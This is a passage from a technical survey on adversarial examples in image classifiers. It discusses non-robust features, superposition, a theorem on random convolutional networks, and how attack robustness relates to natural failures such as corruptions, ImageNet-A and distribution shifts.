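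However, a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can also be very robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task in which every image is almost entirely white or almost entirely black, with pixel values near +1 or −1. With weights of 0.01, a white image scores about 30.7, so changing the score by 0.96 doesn't change the classification. The best linear classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training on photographs produces weights that leave so many images close to a boundary.

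### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label, and that ordinary training rewards a network for using them. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average of

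min y · f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ,

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. The weighted sum above would be one if y · f(x) averaged 0.5, because an aligned change of 0.96 would reduce the average to −0.46. The feature would then point to the wrong class.

To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

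1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, and used PGD to change the image slightly so that the network gave it the target label.
3. They stored the altered image with the target label. To a person, the result looks like a badly mislabelled collection, in which a clear picture of a cat might have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

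In one version, the target class was picked at random for each image. In the other, a fixed rule assigned "deer" to every cat, "frog" to every dog, and so on.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

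Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result for the fixed rule is lower but more convincing, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes in those images would call real cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the small changes that also applies to real deer.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image with only the features that network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore make a classifier robust or brittle even when the training method stays the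 same.

Their account also explains transfer, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar features. They trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with the network ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

If non-robust features help on ordinary images, a network that learns to ignore them should lose accuracy. This fits the average gap of 7.6 points that *VanillaBench* found on CIFAR-10. But not every task forces this loss. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

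### Replies to the experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments on the paper, published in the online journal Distill. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment. The disagreement was mostly about what the result means.

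In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With random target labels, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, well above chance, so some of the 63.3% probably came from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure.) With the fixed rule, the same classifier got 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% doesn't seem to come from robust features.

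Nakkiran showed that a different kind of adversarial example exists. His method pushes an image towards a wrong label on one network while keeping the label correct on ten others. The resulting images fool the first network almost every time but rarely fool a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. In the table, a new network would give correct labels if it learned from the small changes, and labels shifted by the rule if it learned from the visible picture.

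| Budget | Images made with | Success on the original network | Success on a new network | New training: correct labels | New training: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 2.5 | Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

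The new network learned nothing useful about real images from Nakkiran's changes, so at least some adversarial examples are faults of one particular network. The PGD rows also slightly weaken the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that networks trained on their fixed-rule images follow the hidden features more than the visible ones. The claim holds in Nakkiran's ℓ2 run, but in the ℓ∞ run the visible features had more influence.

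The black and white images show how such a fault can arise. Nakkiran mislabelled 10% of 10,000 training images and trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its label for almost every test image. The task has no features that predict the label but can be changed by a small perturbation, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

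Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the experiment needs adversarial changes. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, unaltered and labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. In another version, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained on those pictures and labels then read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which a trained network's answers, even wrong ones, pass on information about how it classifies.

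Ilyas and co-workers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that passing on useful features is exactly what they meant. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the first network's answers just as well, yet a new network can't recover the first one from them. This is a good reply to the claim that any set of a network's answers is enough to recover it. They added that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the data.

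That narrower claim has held up. The changes PGD makes contain information that is useful on real images, so fixing faults such as memorised labels won't get rid of all adversarial examples. The experiment doesn't show what these features are, or how much of a given network's weakness comes from them.

### More features than dimensions

When an attack makes an ordinary network mistake a cat for a deer, the change to the picture usually looks like noise rather than a faint deer, even if the attack works by adding deer features. One possible reason is that networks store many unrelated features in overlapping form.

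Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that a feature such as "fur" or "wheel" corresponds to a direction in this space. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than 500 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

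Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps with those of 100 other features, by +0.1 for some and −0.1 for others. An attacker who changes each of the 100 by 0.05, in whichever direction favours "wheel", raises the reading for "wheel" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the signs were random, the reading would change by about 0.05. An ordinary photograph contains only a few of the 100 features, so the overlap does little harm there. The sum is the same as in the linear explanation, but the overlap gives a reason for a class score to depend on features unrelated to the class.

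*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as they began to store more features than they had dimensions. The paper leaves open how much this matters in real networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the correct class is known for every possible input, the researchers could ignore any changes that altered the correct class.

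They used the overlaps to calculate which change should be most damaging, and PGD found nearly the same one. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.92 and 0.97, while for random changes it was 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When they forced one class to be at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

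The overlaps also determined how well attacks transferred. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 18% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 94% transferred. Shared patterns in the data therefore affect transfer here too, but they do so by influencing how networks pack their features.

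Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer just before the output of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Narrowing this layer from ten dimensions to two made the classifier less robust, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy, and made attacks transfer more often. This is good evidence that packing can cause brittleness in a network that handles real images, but weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, which don't have such a layer. Adversarial images made for the narrowed classifier shifted the original classifier's scores in similar directions but didn't change its labels.

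A network can also be brittle without packing its features. The same paper examines a network that does clock-style addition, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. It gets every sum right and keeps its features at right angles, yet small changes to the input cause errors by disturbing the wave frequencies it calculates with. None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies. Training the network to be certifiably robust raised its accuracy under one small attack from 0% to 85%, but larger changes still exploited the same frequencies.

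Researchers cannot directly set or exactly measure the amount of packing in ordinary image classifiers, so Gorton and Lewis (2025) measured it indirectly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, which should be harder when more features overlap. The autoencoder made smaller errors on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers than on classifiers with standard training. In the final stage of one classifier, PGD images activated about 351 features, compared with 126 for unaltered images.

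Both results fit the packing explanation, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the smaller errors. But the results don't show whether less packing causes robustness or the reverse. If adversarial training makes a network drop features that are predictive but brittle, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, the network will have fewer features left to pack, and less packing would be a result of robustness.

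The simplest version of the packing explanation predicts that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on several architectures and found that the number fell in some cases and rose in others.

| Condition | Effect of adversarial training on the estimated number of features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
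| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Fewer |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | More |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

A network with spare capacity seems to add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some features. This may be why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less packing, because they used ImageNet, a much harder task for a network of that size. The estimates depend on the autoencoder, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute numbers. Even so, a tester can't treat a low feature count as a sign of robustness.

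### A theorem about untrained networks

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel proved a theorem about convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers that applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, like those a developer starts from before training. For any given image with pixel values of at most 1 in size, a single gradient step of limited length has at least a 95% chance of changing such a network's answer.

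The proof combines three facts, all of which hold with high probability. The network's score for the image is no larger than some number a, above or below zero. The gradient at the image has a length of at least C. And within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3. The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more, and following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the score by at least

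(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This is more than a, so the score changes sign. (The full proof needs some extra work to do this in one step.)

The numbers a and C don't depend on the size of the image, but the ℓ2 length of an image with d pixel values grows in proportion to √d unless most of the values are close to zero. The change therefore shrinks as 1/√d relative to the image. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the theorem guarantees a change that is seven times smaller relative to the image. Daniely and Mehalel don't calculate the constant factor, so the theorem gives no actual distance for either. No proof could improve much on the 1/√d rate, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of about this order.

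The theorem rests on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The weights are random | Trained networks |
| There are two classes | Classifiers with ten or a thousand labels |
| The number of layers is fixed | Networks that get deeper as images get larger |
| Layers don't widen much from one to the next | Networks that widen sharply |
| The activation function is smooth | ReLUs, although smooth versions of them qualify |
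| The image is large enough | Small images, with no stated threshold |

Daniely and Mehalel expect that similar methods would work for ReLUs. The first assumption matters far more because an untrained network's outputs are arbitrary, so "adversarial" here only means that a small change to the input reverses the output. Training could make the network more or less brittle, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

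An untrained network can be brittle even though it hasn't learned any features of photographs, so learned features can't be the only source of brittleness. The third fact in the proof is that the network is close to linear around the image, which is what Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Ordinary training therefore starts with a brittle network and doesn't directly optimize for robustness.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues' 2026 attacks on commercial models showed that very large models with far more training data still have the problem. The attacks don't measure the share of pictures on which such models would fail, because an attacker who can choose the picture needs only a few that work.

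### What a tester can infer from a failure

A single adversarial example proves that the classifier makes an error within the perturbation budget, but it is very little evidence of the cause. PGD and Nakkiran's method both fooled the original network more than 98% of the time, although only one of them relied on features that help with real images. To learn more about the cause, the tester has to analyze the example further.

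The easiest check is to add random noise of the same size to the same image. If the noise also changes the label, the image was probably close to a boundary in many directions, and the error could have been found without the search. If only the adversarial change works, its direction matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is why the same change often works on more than one image, so the tester can try it on others. If it works on them too, this suggests a general pattern in how the classifier decides, which matters more than an error on one image.

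An adversarial example is more informative if it transfers, meaning that it also fools a network with a different design and a different random start. The two networks have probably learned something in common from the data, so retraining the same kind of network is unlikely to help. Agreement on the wrong label is stronger evidence than two errors alone. Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial digits to a deep network and a simple linear one. When both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a much less linear one, the figure was 54.3%.

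A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. The change may exploit a fault in one network, as Nakkiran's did. A developer could then try the change on an earlier version from the same training run to see if the fault came from memorising bad labels. But the attacks on the addition network didn't transfer either, and they exploited the method it used to get every sum right. The change may also be too small to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits transferred far better when the changes were larger, so a tester should compare transfer rates only for changes of the same size.

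How a change looks is the least reliable guide to whether it contains anything useful. For the linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, the most damaging change is the pattern of signs of its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a person wouldn't recognise this pattern as having anything to do with 3s and 7s, so a change that looks like noise may follow a simple rule. To check whether a change is useful, a tester can repeat the mislabelled-image experiment on the classifier's own data, preferably with the fixed labelling rule, which Goh's check supports. If the network trained on the mislabelled images does well on ordinary images, the developer should expect that making the classifier ignore the patterns in these changes will make it somewhat less accurate.

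## Whether adversarial and natural failures are the same weakness

The patterns that make a network easy to attack might also cause some of its mistakes on ordinary photographs. If so, searching for adversarial examples also tests for those mistakes, and defending against attacks should make the classifier more reliable in normal use. Otherwise, testers need a separate test for each kind of failure.

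An adversarial example comes from a search that uses a model to choose a change to the image, while a natural failure occurs on a photograph that nobody has altered. The two also differ in how often they occur. In *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified about 24% of ImageNet's validation photographs, whereas the small changes that attacks find practically never arise by chance. Even so, a single badly placed boundary between two labels could cause both kinds of failure.

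### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the main case that adversarial and natural failures are the same weakness. They compare adversarial changes with random noise, starting from a linear classifier.

Take an image that the classifier labels correctly, at a distance D from the flat boundary where the label changes. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part is a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this number exceeds D, so its error rate in noise is

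μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for D gives the distance to the nearest error:

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The distance is positive because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half. The certified radius in randomised smoothing is the same expression, with p = 1 − μ.

Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. This distance doesn't depend on n, the number of values in the image, but the noise has a typical length of σ√n. With three values, a typical noisy image is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

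Random noise with a length of only 0.23 would almost never reach that error, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

### How closely real networks fit

Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy versions caused an error, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. Most images lay close to the line predicted by the linear formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

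The formula can be less accurate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted that a particular wrong label would be 0.081 away, but a targeted attack found it at 0.159. (The paper gives the error rate in noise as 0.21%, but a distance of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%.) For a photograph of a panda, the prediction was 0.246 and the targeted attack succeeded at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found a different wrong label only 0.024 away. The formula predicts the scale of the distances well, but a tester couldn't use it in place of an attack.

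The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to every classifier. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 0.23. For the bound to reach 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million. The theorem covers only the noisy images, so it doesn't prove that clean photographs have errors nearby; the evidence for that is the measured fit.

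Training experiments also support the link. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks more accurate in random noise, and training on random noise made them somewhat more robust to attacks. Several defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, didn't improve accuracy in noise either. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was the exception, because it resisted small changes but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that its boundaries are too far from flat for the formula to apply.

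This is good evidence that adversarial examples and errors on images with Gaussian noise have a common cause. It doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images, and somebody has still altered those images. The harder question is whether the link extends to fog, odd camera angles and new scenes.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Researchers commonly test for natural failures with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as compression. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains the benchmark's usual score, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, a tester divides the classifier's error rate by AlexNet's on the same images, then averages these ratios. A classifier that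 errs on 30% of blurred images, where AlexNet errs on 60%, scores 0.5 for blur.

Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with Gaussian noise and compared it with an ordinary one. The table gives accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
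| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on noise improved accuracy on some corruptions that look nothing like noise, but reduced it on fog and low contrast. Adversarial training had the same drawback. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. An average over all corruptions can hide a loss this large, which would matter for a camera that has to work in fog.

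Even the file format affected the results. The table's figures come from corruptions applied in the computer's memory. On the published version of ImageNet-C, whose files are compressed, the noise-trained network's accuracy in Gaussian noise fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The compression removed most of the benefit of the training, although nobody designed it to fool a classifier.

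### New photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested the link on unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 78 with standard training and 86 intended to be more robust, for instance through adversarial training. The 213 test conditions covered attacks, corruptions and seven natural distribution shifts. One of these shifts, ImageNetV2, is a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Another, ObjectNet, varies the objects' positions, the camera angles and the backgrounds.

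More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so a comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the standard models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new test set from a model with a given accuracy on the old one. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on the old set).

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because the method that made it robust may have lowered its accuracy on both sets. They therefore also define relative robustness:

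τ = (accuracy on the new set with the method) − (accuracy on the new set without it).

Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on the old set and 64% on the new one. After adversarial training, it scores 64% and 55%. The curve predicts 51% on the new set for a model that scores 64% on the old one, so the adversarially trained model's effective robustness is +4 points. Its relative robustness is −9 points, because the ordinary model scored 64% on the new set. The ordinary model is therefore the better choice for classifying the new photographs. A useful method has to improve both measures.

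Few robustness methods made models more accurate on new photographs than their ordinary accuracy predicted. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly, so robustness training could explain little of the difference between models. Taori and colleagues also measured the correlation between models' accuracy on altered images and their effective robustness on new photographs, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none.

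| New photographs | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Single frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

ObjectNet is the nearest test here for varied camera angles, and models that resisted attacks did slightly worse on it than their ordinary accuracy predicted. The low correlations for ImageNetV2 are partly unavoidable, because the best effective robustness on it among the more accurate models was only about 2 points, and a quantity that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The small range also means none of the defences had much effect on the ImageNetV2 photographs.

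Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

Liu and colleagues later compared 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the shifted test sets they used. Models with higher ordinary accuracy did better on Taori and colleagues' new photographs, but *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models, found that more accurate models were generally easier to attack. If both kinds of failure came entirely from one weakness, they should decrease together.

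### Neighbouring video frames

The clearest exception comes from tests on consecutive video frames. Each test uses one starting frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. Adversarially trained models scored higher on these tests than their accuracy on the starting frames alone predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one of the two collections and 4.9 on the other.

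For the models built on ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without adversarial training.

| Video collection | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet videos | +4.3 points | −8.5 points |
| YouTube videos | +3.9 points | −0.7 points |

The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between the single frame and the worst neighbour, but they started lower and usually finished lower too. It makes sense that robustness to attacks carries over, because this test also measures accuracy on the worst of many nearly identical images. Here the differences between images come from a moving camera or object instead of a gradient.

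### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded pictures that users had labelled on sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They deleted a picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and hand-picked clear pictures of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier filter and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 went into the test set.

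ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures in these classes right, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. The researchers estimated their own accuracy at about 90%.

The selection creates a sharp bend in the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

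A simplified model shows why. Suppose all classifiers find the same pictures easy, so a classifier with accuracy a gets the easiest fraction a right. Someone then removes every picture that a classifier with accuracy r gets right. On the remaining pictures, the first classifier's accuracy is

0 if a ≤ r, and (a − r)/(1 − r) if a > r.

With r at 90%, each further point of ordinary accuracy adds 10 points on the filtered set. Real classifiers don't agree as neatly as this calculation assumes, but it shows that filtering alone can produce both the very low scores and the rapid rise after them. The best score on Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way, rose from 59% to 86% in two months.

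ImageNet-A was nearly impossible for classifiers at first, but accuracy soon rose. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites an accuracy of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a large model trained on extra data. The paper describes this data as 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, while Taori and colleagues describe it as 300 million pictures from a Google collection. Researchers still use the test set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) includes it and ObjectNet in an evaluation of image-text models trained to resist attacks.

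The bend also complicates claims about adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly below the new one with ordinary training. The difference is only about 37 pictures, and both models are below the bend, where models fail on nearly every picture. EfficientNet-B7 is above the bend, so it gives a more informative comparison. It scored 38.09% with ordinary training and 44.70% with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples as additional training images.

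Many ImageNet-A failures have causes that a person can see. Li and colleagues noticed that the objects were often small or in unusual surroundings, such as a stingray on the shore. When volunteers cropped the pictures to the main object, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the researchers repeated the test with the object at roughly its original size and got 16.94%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the background. The volunteers also discarded 127 pictures that had several labelled objects or an unrecognisable one, so a few of the failures were due to faults in the test set.

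Mistaking a stingray for a volcano because of the landscape behind it is a different problem from misclassifying a stingray after an invisible change to the image's pixels. In both cases the network relies on something other than the animal, but making the network ignore tiny changes won't necessarily stop it from relying on the background.

### Other models, new angles and retraining

The two kinds of failure differ in how long they last when something else changes.

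| Change | Adversarial examples | Failures on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Another network classifies the same image | 0.8% to 82.5% still fooled a new network in Nakkiran's tests, depending on the attack and budget | About 98% of ImageNet-A fooled a new ResNet-50, but many milder failures affect only one model |
| Someone photographs the object from a new angle | A change to the pixels of one file is absent from the new photograph | The failure may disappear, remain or give a different wrong label |
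| The developer trains on similar failures | Robust accuracy rises, although new attacks still succeed | Training on 80% of ImageNet-A gave no clear gain on the rest |

The comparison in the last row is unequal because adversarial training makes new examples throughout training, whereas 80% of ImageNet-A is only 6,000 pictures. The result still shows that these pictures have no simple common pattern that a ResNet-50 can learn from a few thousand examples.

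Changing the viewing angle does not always defeat an attacker, who can alter the object itself and look for a change that works from many positions. Natural failures can also be erratic. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier kept changing its label for a swimming alligator between video frames, to labels including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A tester can also search for camera angles that cause failures. Liu and colleagues' tests include ImageNet-V, which contains 10,000 images of 3D objects from viewpoints found using an attack.

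Zhang and colleagues looked for a direct overlap between the two kinds of failure. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 33,071 |
| Only the ordinary network right | 5,002 |
| Only the adversarially trained network right | 2,140 |
| Both wrong | 9,787 |

The adversarially trained network correctly classified 2,140 photographs that the ordinary network got wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to non-robust features, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to be useful on average. They argue that the patterns point to the wrong label on these photographs. If they are right, attacks and ordinary photographs can expose the same weakness. However, these errors are only 18% of the ordinary network's total, and some of them may have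 nothing to do with non-robust features, since any two networks will disagree on some images.

Removing fine detail from these 2,140 photographs let the ordinary network get 31.8% of them right. The network had started with none right, so any change to the images could only raise its score, which weakens this evidence. In a better test, the researchers put the fine detail of a misclassified photograph into another photograph that both networks got right. The second photograph took on the first one's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. These natural patterns therefore seem to depend on the particular picture around them, whereas an adversarial change often works on several images.

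Which photographs fail also depends on the model. The groups of photographs that only the adversarially trained network got right typically overlapped by less than 15% between different architectures (the number in both groups divided by the number in either). Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and added 873 others. A tester who rechecked only the original failures after such a change would find a third of them gone and might think the classifier had improved, although its overall rate of such failures had hardly changed.

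These results differ from those for ImageNet-A, where nearly every failure carried over to a new network, mainly because the pictures were selected differently. Hendrycks and colleagues removed any picture that either classifier came close to getting right, which favours failures that many models share. Zhang and colleagues collected pictures that one network got right and another got wrong, which favours failures that models don't share. Neither set is therefore a typical sample of natural failures.

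### Where the findings conflict

Ford and colleagues' main result doesn't conflict with Taori and colleagues', because the first concerns random changes to a given picture and the second concerns new pictures. For example, a network may learn to recognise a noisy chair without learning to recognise a chair lying on its side. Taori and colleagues' data also largely confirm the link between attacks and noise.

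The results count against Ford and colleagues' broader suggestion that robustness to attacks should improve together with performance on more general and realistic corruptions. Their own fog and contrast results are exceptions to this pattern. Taori and colleagues also found that training on one kind of corruption seldom helped much with others.

Results conflict on whether adversarial training helps with new photographs. It lowered accuracy on most of Liu and colleagues' shifted test sets, but Taori and colleagues report a clear gain on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step improved on both measures there, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than ordinary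 ones. This may help more with a painting or sculpture that has the right shape and the wrong texture than with a change in background or camera angle.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It analyzes a linear classifier with two features: a core feature that always matches the correct label, as a bird's body matches its species, and a spurious feature that usually does, as a water background usually appears with waterbirds. The test data contain equal numbers of birds in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly.

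To simplify the mathematics, the researchers train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation moves every feature by the same amount ε towards the wrong label. If the spurious feature has size μ₂ and agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of cases, its average usefulness falls from (2ζ − 1)μ₂ to (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε, while the core feature's falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε. Some invented values with ε = 0.5 illustrate the effect.

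| Core feature μ₁ | Spurious feature μ₂ | Agreement ζ | Core feature loses | Spurious feature loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 70% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% | 25% | 19% |

In the first two cases, the perturbation weakens the background more than the bird, so relying more on the bird should help the new classifier. In the third, the background is easy to recognise and nearly always matches the label, so the perturbation makes the bird relatively less useful. This simple calculation leaves out how the classifier combines the features, but it gives the same pattern as Wang and colleagues' full analysis. Perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget can help if the spurious correlation is moderate, or if it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. They do harm if the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. Perturbations within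 an ℓ2 budget mostly did harm, because they move a feature further when the classifier relies on it more.

Experiments on artificial data with two features matched the theory, including when the classifier had standard adversarial training. Wang and colleagues didn't test the theory on photographs, where it is hard to measure how separable the bird and the background are. The theory would explain why adversarial training helps on one collection and harms on another, but a developer can't yet use it to predict the effect on a new collection. The developer would have to test the classifier with and without adversarial training on unaltered photographs from the intended use.

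## Whether a failed attack shows that a classifier is robust

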